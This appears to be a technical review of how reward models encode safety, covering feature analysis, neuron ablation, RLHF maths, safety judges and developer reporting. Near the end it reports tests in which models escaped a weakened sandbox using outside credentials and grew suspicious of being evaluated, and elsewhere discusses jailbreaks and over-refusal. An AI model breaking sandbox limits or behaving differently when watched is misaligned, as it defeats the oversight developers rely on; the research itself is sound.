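Researchers use a probe to look for a property they chose in advance. With a sparse autoencoder, they first find recurring patterns in the activations and then work out what each one means. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of many possible patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use features because a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, while a feature is more likely to respond to one.

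In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied this method to two reward models, built from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 3.2. They trained both on about 102,000 preference pairs from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. The models scored 92.30% and 94.86% on RewardBench's safety section. The search for features had five steps.

1. They took activations from three quarters of the way up the reward model and trained the autoencoder to reconstruct them. It has 16,384 features, keeps the 64 most active for each input and sets the rest to zero.
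2. They trained it first on 100 million tokens of general web text, because safety data are scarce, and then on the safety pairs. In the second stage they used only the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, where the model tends to gather information about the whole sentence.
3. For each feature, they added up its activation over all the chosen answers, which gives h⁺, and over all the rejected answers, which gives h⁻.
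4. They calculated a contrastive score for each feature from these two totals.
5. They ranked the features by the size of that score, ignoring its sign, and asked GPT-4o to rate how closely the top ones related to safety, from 1 to 5, based on text that activated them. They kept only those rated 5, which left 32.

The contrastive score is

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ across all the features. A positive score means that the feature is more active in chosen answers, and a negative score means that it is more active in rejected ones. The constant C stops rare features from dominating the ranking. Suppose C is 100. A feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 200 / 500 = 0.4. A feature that was barely active, with totals of 2 and 0, would score a perfect 1 without C but scores only about 0.02 with it.

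The top-ranked feature, number 1472, scored 0.59. Under the scoring formula, that means it was at least 3.9 times as active in the chosen answers as in the rejected ones. Other features in the final set respond to text about data privacy, stereotypes, insults, cybercrime and refusals to give illegal guidance.

GPT-4o gave much higher safety ratings to the 100 features with the largest contrastive scores than to 100 random ones, so the score finds features related to safety. On 500 random features, GPT-4o's ratings were identical to people's more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points. Shi and colleagues also used the features to choose which preference pairs to edit. These edits could make retrained reward models noticeably less safe, or slightly safer, with little effect on general chat scores.

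Both reward models were trained on safety data, so finding safety features in them does not show whether a reward model trained only on helpfulness would have any. The features could come from the base model, from the 102,000 pairs, or from both. To find out which, a researcher would have to train the same kind of autoencoder on the base model and on a helpfulness-only reward model built from it, then look for matching features in each.

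A contrastive score also describes a correlation, so a feature may be more active in chosen answers without affecting the reward model's score. Shi and colleagues checked this for feature 3389, which responds to refusals and to text that discourages violence. They multiplied its activation by five while the reward model was scoring answers. The scores of chosen answers rose by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 points in 20 ordinary chat pairs.

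This is direct evidence that the feature can influence the score, though Shi and colleagues rightly call it preliminary. They report the effect on the rejected answer's score for only one pair. In that pair, the chosen answer's score rose from 4.72 to 5.94 and the rejected answer's stayed the same. Without the rejected scores for the other pairs, a reader can't tell how much their margins changed. Multiplying a feature by five may also take the model outside its normal range. Setting the feature to zero would better indicate how much ordinary scores depend on it.

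### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Some of these safety features may detect refusals rather than harm. GPT-4o's instructions reserved the top rating for features strongly related to safety, and gave "unsafe content or refusal" as the example. A feature that responds to "I cannot help with that" after any request, even a harmless one, would therefore qualify for that rating. The training data make such features more likely because they include WildGuardMix, from which a guard model learned to treat refusal phrases as a sign of safety.

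Examples from the study support the same conclusion. Shi and colleagues combined the 32 features into a safety score for each pair, which is positive when the features rate the chosen answer as safer. In one pair, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The chosen answer gives writing advice, while the rejected one refuses as if the request were about real poison. The safety score is −1.39, so the features rate the mistaken refusal as safer. The score is −3.94 for a request to make an animated image from a copyrighted cartoon, where the rejected answer is also a refusal. The features don't always rate refusals as safer. When a user asks for tips on stabbing enemies in a video game, the features rate the helpful answer as safer by 2.66.

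The descriptions of features are not always reliable either. GPT-4o describes feature 1472 as responding to content that engages in or promotes harm, yet the feature is more active in the chosen answers. The description of feature 11702 emphasises respect and the avoidance of harm, but that feature is more active in the rejected answers. Both features may respond to the subject of harm, whether the answer condemns it or takes part in it.

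Chat models can represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a different direction in the models' activations for each. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction made the models treat harmless requests as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction tended to make the models refuse without changing their judgement of whether the request was harmful. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training, weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely in place.

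If reward models inherit both the harm and refusal directions, researchers using a probe or feature search that doesn't separate them could mistake refusal for harm. To tell them apart, researchers could use the four-answer test for refusal phrases, recording a feature's activation on each answer and checking whether it depends on the apology or the harmful instructions.

### A reward model built from features

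In an ordinary reward model, the layers above a feature can use it, ignore it or reverse its effect. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoided this problem by building a reward model, SARM, whose score is a weighted sum of autoencoder features:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … ,

where z is a feature's activation and w its weight. They trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discarded every layer above it, and then trained the weights and the lower layers on ordinary preference pairs.

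The sign of a feature's weight in SARM shows whether the feature raises or lowers the score. A feature that GPT-4o linked to unethical or dangerous advice has a weight of −0.000877, and one linked to privacy and ethical considerations has a weight of +0.000706. The weights are tiny because many features, some with large activations, contribute to each score. The largest version of SARM scored 91.3% on RewardBench 2's safety section, compared with 94.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model trained on a similar collection of pairs. SARM's average across the whole benchmark was slightly higher than the Skywork model's.

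Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Scores rose clearly for the correct answers to RewardBench 2's safety prompts and barely changed for all the other answers. This shows that the score depends on the feature, but not that the feature detects harm. Many of those correct answers are refusals, so a feature that detects refusals could produce a similar result. A test on refusals of harmless requests would distinguish a harm feature from a refusal feature, since increasing the weight of a refusal feature would raise those scores too.

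### Switching neurons off

SARM's design makes it easy to see what the score is based on, but most reward models aren't built this way. In those models, a researcher can switch off a set of units and see whether the model's preferences change. Tanwar and Atanasova did this with their 54 small reward models.

They worked with neurons, the individual units in the middle of each layer's feed-forward network. For each model, they calculated every neuron's average activation on the data the model had been trained for, and selected the 10% with the highest averages. They called these helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness-only models and harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness-only models. They then set the selected neurons to zero and repeated the benchmark tests.

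Switching off the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness-only models lowered their average accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness-only models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that each set of neurons supports its own objective and inhibits the other.

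A general loss of signal would produce the same pattern. If a reward model's preferences became random, it would be right 50% of the time on every task with two answers, so its accuracy would fall where it had been better than chance and rise where it had been worse. The harmlessness-only models preferred the refusal on nearly every XSTest prompt, so damage of any kind would probably lower their accuracy on the harmful prompts and raise it on the harmless ones.

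The results fit this explanation closely. The table shows accuracy before and after ablation on XSTest and on AlpacaEval Easy, one of the helpfulness tasks.

| Reward models | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness-only | XSTest, harmful prompts | 98.67 | 71.18 |
| Harmlessness-only | XSTest, harmless prompts | 5.76 | 32.83 |
| Harmlessness-only | AlpacaEval Easy | 17.83 | 35.39 |
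| Helpfulness-only | XSTest, harmful prompts | 11.51 | 27.49 |
| Helpfulness-only | XSTest, harmless prompts | 91.36 | 70.12 |
| Helpfulness-only | AlpacaEval Easy | 87.39 | 69.00 |

The 20 tasks with two answers give 40 comparisons across the two types of model. Accuracy moved closer to 50% in 37 of them, and in the other three it had started within a point of 50%. If a set of neurons had been suppressing an ability to judge the other objective, removing them should have moved accuracy well past 50% on some tasks, but no average ended more than about two points past it.

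Two other results suggest that ablation caused general damage. The scores of both chosen and rejected answers clustered more tightly around zero after ablation. Accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons of the kind each model was trained on also fell to within three percentage points of 50% in half of the 18 combinations of base model and training data.

GPT-2 Medium is an exception that supports the original claim. With its harmlessness neurons turned off, the harmlessness-only version preferred the answer on 71% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 6%, and preferred refusal on 39% of the harmful prompts, down from nearly 100%. Loss of signal alone doesn't explain this reversal. But it happened in one of six base models, and the same procedure changed almost nothing in GPT-2 Large, so averages over the six hide a great deal of variation.

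The replacement value also matters. Setting a neuron to zero can be a drastic change if its activation is normally high, and Tanwar and Atanasova selected the neurons with the highest average activations. They also tried replacing each activation with its mean, which is usually a milder change. With mean replacement, average accuracy on the held-out comparisons ranged from 6.69% for one kind of model to 79.38% for another. The results also varied so much between runs that they did not use this method for the main experiments.

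Switching off random neurons did less damage, so the selected ones do matter to the score. A better control would switch off equally active neurons that are unrelated to the objective. Tanwar and Atanasova also tried selecting the neurons whose activations changed most during preference training, but this had less effect than selecting the most active ones. That is a further hint that much of the damage comes from removing very active neurons of any kind.

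The ablation can't show whether the helpfulness-only models had unused information about harm, because removing information changes a score only if the score reflected it. These models preferred refusals almost equally often on harmful and harmless prompts before the ablation, and still did afterwards (27% and 30%). Comparing a probe on these models with the same probe on the base model would be more informative, but Tanwar and Atanasova don't report that comparison.

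### Neurons that both objectives share

The helpfulness and harmlessness neurons overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer. Tanwar and Atanasova define overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Random sets of 10% of the neurons, drawn without matching layers, would overlap by only about 5%, but that comparison is less fair because the selected neurons are mostly in the later layers, which makes chance overlaps more common.

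The excess over chance is real but may have nothing to do with values. Some neurons are highly active on almost any English text, and they would appear in both sets. Both reward models also started from the same base model, so they would share any neurons that were already highly active in it. Tanwar and Atanasova could check this by calculating the same averages in the base model and removing the neurons that are highly active in all three models.

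They next switched off groups of neurons in the mixed models. Switching off the shared neurons lowered average accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. The drops were 1.2 and 0.8 points, respectively, for neurons only in the harmlessness set, and 0.0 and 0.8 points for neurons only in the helpfulness set.

These averages combine tasks where refusal is right with tasks where answering is right. The mixed models are the only ones of the 54 that distinguish harmful from harmless requests to a useful degree, so it is worth calculating what happened to that ability. The table does this for XSTest. (The starting figures differ by one or two points from those given earlier for the same models, because the paper reports slightly different averages for this experiment.)

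| Neurons switched off | Refusal wins, harmful prompts | Refusal wins, harmless prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 37.7 | 49.6 |
| Shared | 61.8 | 43.5 | 18.3 |
| Only in the harmlessness set | 82.3 | 31.5 | 50.8 |
| Only in the helpfulness set | 86.5 | 39.3 | 47.2 |

Removing the shared neurons reduced the mixed models' ability to distinguish the two kinds of prompt by almost two thirds. On RM-Bench, which has some of the same prompts, the difference fell from 40.1 to 16.6. Removing the neurons found only in the harmlessness set made refusals less likely to win on both kinds of prompt and left the difference almost unchanged, so those neurons seem to contribute a general preference for refusal.

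This is the best evidence in the experiment that a reward model's score depends on information about harm, or about the topics and wording that go with it. It doesn't show that the shared neurons are specific to harm, because removing them also lowered accuracy on AlpacaEval Easy from 88.6% to about 70%. Tanwar and Atanasova switched off random neurons in the mixed models too, but they report the effect only on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons, so these benchmark results have no random baseline.

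### Copying activations between models

Tanwar and Atanasova used activation patching to test whether the shared neurons carry the same information in the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models, or whether each model uses them differently. They ran the helpfulness-only and mixed models on the same input, copied the shared neurons' activations from the helpfulness-only model into the mixed model, and recorded whether the mixed model's accuracy on each task rose or fell. They then did the same with activations from the harmlessness-only model. A task scored +1 if both patches changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

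On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.500 for the shared neurons and 0.375 for random neurons. If every patch had some effect, these averages mean the two patches pushed in opposite directions 75% of the time for shared neurons and about 31% for random ones. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the two objectives compete for the same neurons, and that this helps explain why mixed models do worse than specialists.

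The result is stronger evidence than the overlap because it comes from an intervention, but it covers only eight tasks and six base models. The baseline is also noisy. A second set of random neurons, chosen as a control for the unshared ones, averaged 0.000. Helpfulness tasks showed no clear disagreement, and the values were −0.039 for the shared neurons and 0.088 for random ones. The measure uses only the direction of each change, so a shift of a tenth of a point counts as much as one of 20 points.

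A general preference for complying or refusing is enough to explain the disagreement on harmlessness tasks. In seven of the eight tasks, the reward model chooses between a refusal and an answer, and the eighth is similar. If patching in activations from the helpfulness-only model pushes the mixed model towards compliance, and patching in those from the harmlessness-only model pushes it towards refusal, the two patches will have opposite effects whether or not the request is harmful. Consistent with this, the shared neurons showed the same amount of disagreement on harmful and harmless prompts, with −0.33 for both halves of XSTest and −0.67 for both halves of RM-Bench.

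A researcher could test whether a reward model uses information about harm by patching activations between two prompts. The model would first score a refusal and an answer to "How can I read my partner's messages without her knowing?", then score the same kinds of response to the harmless twin about the user's own messages. Copying selected activations from the first run into the second should lower the compliance margin if those activations carry information about harm and the score depends on it. Repeating this over many pairs of twins in a helpfulness-only model would show whether its score uses that information at all.

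## How the reward changes the trained model's safety

A reward model can score a harmful answer above a refusal without making the policy trained on it dangerous. The error affects the policy only if the policy sometimes writes the harmful answer during training. The size of the effect then depends on the training settings and on how much higher the harmful answer scores.

### From a preference to a policy

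In symbols, the ideal policy under RLHF's drift penalty of strength β is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π₀ and π are the starting and trained policies, x is the prompt and y is an answer.

In a hypothetical case, a policy complies with a harmful request 10% of the time and refuses otherwise, and the reward model scores compliance 2 points higher than refusal. The odds of compliance start at 1 to 9, and training multiplies them by e^(2/β). With β = 1, the factor is about 7.4, which raises compliance to about 45%. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 55, which raises compliance to about 86%. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a β that keeps the policy close to its starting behavior with one reward model may not do so with another that uses a wider scale.

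Developers can also use a reward model without any training, through best-of-n selection, which samples n answers and returns the one with the highest score. If the reward model always prefers compliance, the system refuses only when all n answers are refusals. If each answer has a 10% chance of complying, a system with n = 16 complies 1 − 0.9¹⁶ of the time, or about 81%. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so even a margin of 0.02 would give the same 81%. In the trained policy with β = 1, the same margin would raise compliance only from 10% to 10.2%.

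The starting policy matters a great deal in all these cases.

| Compliance before | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 86% | 81% |
| 1% | 7% | 36% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 1.6% |

A team that starts from a cautious chat model may therefore see little harm from a reward model that would make a less cautious model much less safe. If the team later lowers β, trains for longer or changes the starting model, the same reward model could make the trained model less safe.

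### What the formula leaves out

Real training runs usually stop before they reach this optimum, because the number of training steps and the learning rate limit how far the policy moves. Bai and colleagues set the penalty to 0.001 and thought it might be unnecessary. At the optimum, a margin of 2 points would then multiply the odds of compliance by e^2000, so a policy that complied even occasionally would end up complying every time.

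The policy also has to produce an answer before training can reinforce it. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the policy writes several answers to each prompt and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. With groups of eight, a policy that complies 10% of the time writes at least one compliant answer in 57% of groups, while one that complies 0.1% of the time does so in fewer than 1%. If all eight answers are refusals, it has no effect that the reward model would score a compliant answer higher.

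The formula applies to each prompt separately, so the choice of training prompts also affects the policy's safety. If no training prompt contains a harmful request, the reward model never scores an answer to one, and the policy's behaviour on such requests changes only through generalisation. Bai and colleagues partly corrected their over-cautious policies by training them on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

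The policy learns from the total reward, which may include terms besides the reward model's score. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, combines the score of a Skywork reward model with a penalty that grows with the length of the answer. Suppose the harmful instructions in the invented case are 280 words longer than the refusal, and the penalty is 0.01 points a word. The instructions then lose 2.8 points more than the refusal does, so complying scores 0.8 points below refusing. The policy would become safer on this request for a reason unrelated to harm, and testing only the policy would not reveal that the reward model scores the harmful instructions higher.

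### Policies trained for helpfulness alone

In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that a reward model's preference for more harmful answers carried over into the policy. Their reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons scored far below chance on harmlessness comparisons. Crowdworkers found it much easier to provoke harmful answers from policies trained only for helpfulness than from policies trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This comparison doesn't show whether helpfulness training made the first group more harmful or just failed to make it safer.

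An experiment at OpenAI found that training for helpfulness alone can make a policy safer. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on helpfulness comparisons that included no requests for unsafe content. On requests that the policy should refuse, the reward model's scores did not distinguish good refusals from judgemental ones, or either from answers with disallowed content. When they trained a medium-sized policy against this reward model, again without unsafe requests, the share of answers free of disallowed content rose from 71.1% to 84.9%. (The paper's appendix seems to swap two column headings, and these figures follow the reading that matches its text.) Mu and colleagues suggest that helpfulness data encourage politeness, which may be associated with safety.

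The two results may differ because the reward models did. Bai and colleagues' model scored the more harmful answer higher, while OpenAI's seems to have scored the two answers about equally, and the formula predicts no change when the margin is zero. Even so, a larger version of OpenAI's policy gave disallowed content in about 31% of its answers to unsafe prompts from WildChat, the public collection of real conversations.

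More recent studies also differ on whether training for helpfulness erodes the effects of earlier training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in language models acting as agents, the gains from safety training mostly survived later training for helpfulness. It suggests that safe and helpful behaviour overlap in these tasks, so a model trained for safety may already be close to a local optimum for helpfulness. No order of training led the models to strategies that were both safe and helpful, although the dataset contained some. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Brazilek and Seawell, 2026) reports that training for helpfulness weakened compassionate values instilled earlier, by an amount that varied by domain.

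Some developers use "helpful-only" for a different kind of model, which they deliberately train to comply with harmful requests, for instance to measure dangerous capabilities. Because such a model learns from examples of harmful compliance, its behaviour is poor evidence about policies trained on ordinary helpfulness judgements.

*CleanRM* (2026) measures the reward model's effect more directly, by changing only the reward model and comparing the resulting policies. It uses safety preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF to compare reward models trained on the raw labels with others trained after correcting for labelling errors. With one existing correction method, the safety score of a policy based on Qwen3 8B rose from 0.665 to 0.705 on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and from 0.287 to 0.401 on a second test. The paper's own method did better still. Correcting for labelling errors therefore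 led to safer policies, but the scores don't measure whether the policies also refused more harmless requests.

### A separate model for harm

Several designs leave the helpfulness reward unchanged and add a separate signal for safety. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) had crowdworkers rank each pair of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. It then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers, on the harmlessness rankings.

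This reward model favours some dangerous answers by design. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness, and the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

Crowdworkers also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and an extra term in the cost model's loss pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Because zero is meant to separate safe from unsafe answers on every prompt, the training algorithm can average costs across prompts and compare the average with a limit. An ordinary reward model has no such reference point, because its scores can shift by an arbitrary amount from prompt to prompt.

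Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost within the limit. It does this by maximising

reward − λ × cost,

where λ is a weight that rises when the average cost is too high and falls when it is low enough. In the invented case, suppose that complying costs 3 points more than refusing. With λ = 1, the 2-point advantage for complying becomes a 1-point disadvantage, and with β = 1 compliance falls from 10% to about 4%. With λ = 0.5, complying is still ahead by half a point, and compliance rises to about 15%.

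Over three rounds of training, the share of answers that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final policy as much more helpful than the starting one, so it had not learned to refuse everything. Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable weight with seven fixed ones and found that none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well. Not all of the improvement comes from the algorithm, because in the second and third rounds the team also added prompts based on successful attacks on the model.

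Testing the final policy would not show that the reward model prefers some dangerous answers, or how heavily the policy's safety depends on the cost model. Another team that reused the reward model without the cost model could get a much less safe policy. The cost model was also less accurate than one might expect from the 2.45%. In the last two rounds, it correctly classified about 85% of test answers as safe or unsafe and identified the more harmful of two answers about three quarters of the time.

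The limit also applies only to the average cost. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is very harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and proposes a version meant to meet it with high confidence.

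### Adding written rules to a helpfulness reward

Mu and colleagues kept their helpful-only reward model and added a rule-based reward. A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that simple statements about an answer are true, such as that it contains a short apology or that it judges the user. The total reward is

r(helpfulness) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … ,

where each φ is one of these probabilities, or a combination of them, and each w is a weight.

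The team chose the weights by generating several answers to each prompt, from an ideal one to one with disallowed content, and ranking them by the rules. For each pair, the loss is

max(0, 1 + total(worse answer) − total(better answer)),

which reaches zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. The weights therefore take account of what the helpfulness model already prefers, and correct it where necessary. Before training any policy, the team checked the total reward on held-out prompts by comparing each answer's score with that of the ideal answer to the same prompt.

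The researchers then compared three policies. In the human evaluation, researchers labelled each answer without knowing which policy had produced it. F1, the harmonic mean of the two percentages, is high only if both are high.

| Reward used in training | Answers free of disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.64 | 98.13 | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness plus human safety labels | 100.00 | 84.70 | 91.7 |
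| Helpfulness plus rules | 97.27 | 97.01 | 97.1 |

The rules gave the best F1. Suspiciously, the helpfulness-only policy also beat the one trained on human safety labels, probably because the first column counts answers to every prompt, and evaluators considered 283 of the 353 prompts harmless. If the helpfulness-only policy's unsafe answers, 6.4% of the total, all came from the 70 harmful prompts, it failed on nearly a third of them, which would be consistent with the 31% failure rate on WildChat.

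The public tests avoid this problem by using WildChat for unsafe requests and XSTest for harmless ones.

| Reward used in training | WildChat answers free of disallowed content | XSTest requests answered | F1 (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 69.3 | 99.5 | 81.7 |
| Helpfulness plus human safety labels | 99.8 | 95.5 | 97.6 |
| Helpfulness plus rules | 96.0 | 99.5 | 97.7 |

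Here the model trained with rules and the model trained with human labels did about equally well, and both did much better than the model trained for helpfulness alone. The model trained with rules made fewer needless refusals and used far less human data, but its overall lead depends on the mix of test prompts.

The same project shows why a team should test the reward model before training a policy on it. The policy trained on the first batch of human safety data refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation, and so got a "perfect" safety score. The reward model had been trained on about three times as many examples of good refusals as bad ones, and it scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of its training set. Mu and colleagues noticed the fault only after training the policy, although a two-sided test of the reward model could have caught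 it earlier. They added more low-ranked refusals and retrained the reward model, and the results in the tables come from this corrected version.

A good safety result for the final policy doesn't show which part of training produced it. The rule-trained policy also learned from written examples of ideal answers before reinforcement learning. When the team kept those examples but removed the rules, safety still improved moderately over the helpfulness-only policy. Testing a policy only on harmful requests can also miss a weak grader. The largest grader judged 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest only 44%, yet the policies trained with graders of different sizes were about equally safe, though the smaller graders led to more over-refusal.

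### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

OpenAI's later method, safe-completion training, gives the policy credit for helping within safe limits. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, define the reward as

helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. Safety is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy on content, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for minor ones. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by giving a clear refusal with useful alternatives.

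OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of how thieves steal cars, but not practical instructions. Some invented scores illustrate how the reward treats different answers to a question about car theft.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Overview with some risky details | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Broad overview with advice on protecting a car | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
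| Refusal with no explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Adding the two scores would give the working instructions 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so a small scoring error could reverse their order. Multiplying them gives any response with a safety score of zero a combined score of zero, however helpful it is.

Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two models that otherwise had the same design and training recipe. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and sampled four answers to each. Safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and kept it about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. It also increased helpfulness and made the remaining violations less severe. The researchers averaged helpfulness only over safe answers, so the two models' averages cover somewhat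 different sets of answers.

A safe final policy is weak evidence of what the helpfulness score rewards. That score might strongly favour dangerous detail, but a correct safety score would keep this preference from affecting the policy. If the safety score mistakenly gave 1.0 to a dangerous answer, the full preference for harmful detail would affect the policy's training. A test of the policy would reveal the problem only if its prompts produced such answers and its grader recognised them as dangerous. Both scores are also based only on the prompt and the final answer, not on the policy's reasoning.

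### Different rewards for reasoning and answers

Two methods from 2026 do reward the reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It rewards the model for concluding in its reasoning that such a prompt is safe, and for giving an answer that agrees with that conclusion. A test that checks only the final answers would miss any disagreement between the reasoning and the answer.

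In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) give the model two rewards on harmful prompts, one for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and one for a safe final answer. They aim to make the model consider what a request might mean before it decides whether to refuse. A moderation model scores both the reasoning and the answer, and the reward for harmful reasoning is capped at 0.3. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a Skywork reward model's score and a judgement by GPT-5-mini. The Skywork model is never used on the harmful prompts, so any preference it had for dangerous answers to them would not directly affect training.

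The resulting model has 1.5 billion parameters, and Kim and Kumar report that it balances safety and over-refusal better than other open models of its size. In their first attempt, they added the two rewards together and applied the total to the whole response. The model's reasoning became increasingly harmful, this spread to harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. They fixed the problem by applying each reward only to its own part of the response. The answers to harmful prompts were equally safe in both versions, so a test of those answers alone would have shown no difference.

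### Validating a safety judge before and during training

All these designs depend on a model that recognises harm, and training may push the policy towards harmful answers that the model misses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied this risk with Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. On harmful prompts, the reward is 1 minus that probability. On other prompts, the judge penalises refusals, and in one version it also rewards helpfulness.

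They proposed four stages of checks.

1. Before training, fix the wording of the judge's questions, and find the lowest confidence level at which its verdicts are at least 95% accurate. For Jev, this was 0.93.
2. Test the judge on answers that people have labelled, to see which kinds of error it makes.
3. During training, use other judges to track how much harm it misses.
4. Have people label a sample of answers from late in training.

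In the second stage, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers as safe, and it never confidently flagged a harmless one. Two open safety classifiers each missed about half of the same 30 answers. One of them would have been expected to miss about three if its errors were independent of Jev's.

The third stage distinguishes between the share of harmful answers that the judge confidently passes and the number that it confidently passes. In an invented example, each row covers 1,000 answers to harmful prompts.

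| | Harmful answers | Confidently passed as safe | Share of harmful answers passed | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 200 | 40 | 20% | 4.0% |
| Late in training | 30 | 15 | 50% | 1.5% |

In most of the 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, Lee and colleagues found that the policy became safer but the judge came to miss half of the remaining harm. The amount of missed harm fell in all 11 runs, but the fall was statistically significant in only seven. When they used a pass-or-fail reward instead, the amount of missed harm rose significantly in both runs. A pass-or-fail reward gives the same score to an answer with a harm probability of 0.4 as to one with 0.01, so the policy gains nothing by replacing the first with the second.

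With the helpfulness term included, the method cut the success rate of HarmBench attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 0.287 to at most 0.033, a large improvement by the usual measure. But an automated test of the final policy can miss the same kinds of harmful answers as the judge. Human auditors found ten harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed, and frontier language models acting as judges caught at most one of them.

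A judge's provider may also release a new version after a team has validated the old one. Lee and colleagues repeated the offline checks on a newer version of Jev for $0.14 and found 29 confident misses, down from 30. They recommend repeating those checks and the training checks after every update, and all four stages when a team switches judges.

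## What training teams report measuring

A training team can check for safety in four places: the finished policy, the transcripts the policy writes during training, the training environments, and the reward model. A training environment is a set of tasks with a grader, the code or model that scores each attempt. Recent public documents contain many measurements of finished policies but almost none of how reward models score safe and unsafe answers.

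The table sorts what developers have published since late 2025. "Number" means a safety figure, "practice" means a described check without one, and "silent" means the documents and sections discussed below contain neither.

| Developer | Finished policy | Training transcripts | Environments and graders | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Practice, with details in system cards | Practice | Practice | Practice |
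| Anthropic | Number | Number | Practice, plus one error rate | Silent |
| NVIDIA | Silent | Silent | Silent | Practice |
| Google, Meta, makers of open reward models | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

A team that reports no measurement may still have done the work, since developers run many tests that they never publish. "Not checked" is even weaker evidence, because it implies nothing about what those developers disclose.

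### Tests of the finished policy

Anthropic's newest figures measure how often models exceed their authorised scope. In November 2026, the company released two versions of one underlying model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) distinguishes them by their safeguards against misuse. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 test scenarios in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, which Anthropic had deliberately weakened. In most scenarios, the model could solve the task only by escaping the sandbox. The table shows how often each model used credentials or files from outside it.

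| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 21% to 3.1% between two versions of Mythos is large, but the figures don't show which part of training produced it. A better reward model, new training environments or new written examples could each have caused it. Some of the fall may also come from the model recognising the test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being evaluated, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

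System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, also concentrate on the finished policy. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists tests of dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks, user wellbeing, bias, and requests that touch on the company's usage policy. The card for version 5.2 seems to add little about training. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on that card, thezvi found no meaningful differences between the card's summary of model training and earlier ones.

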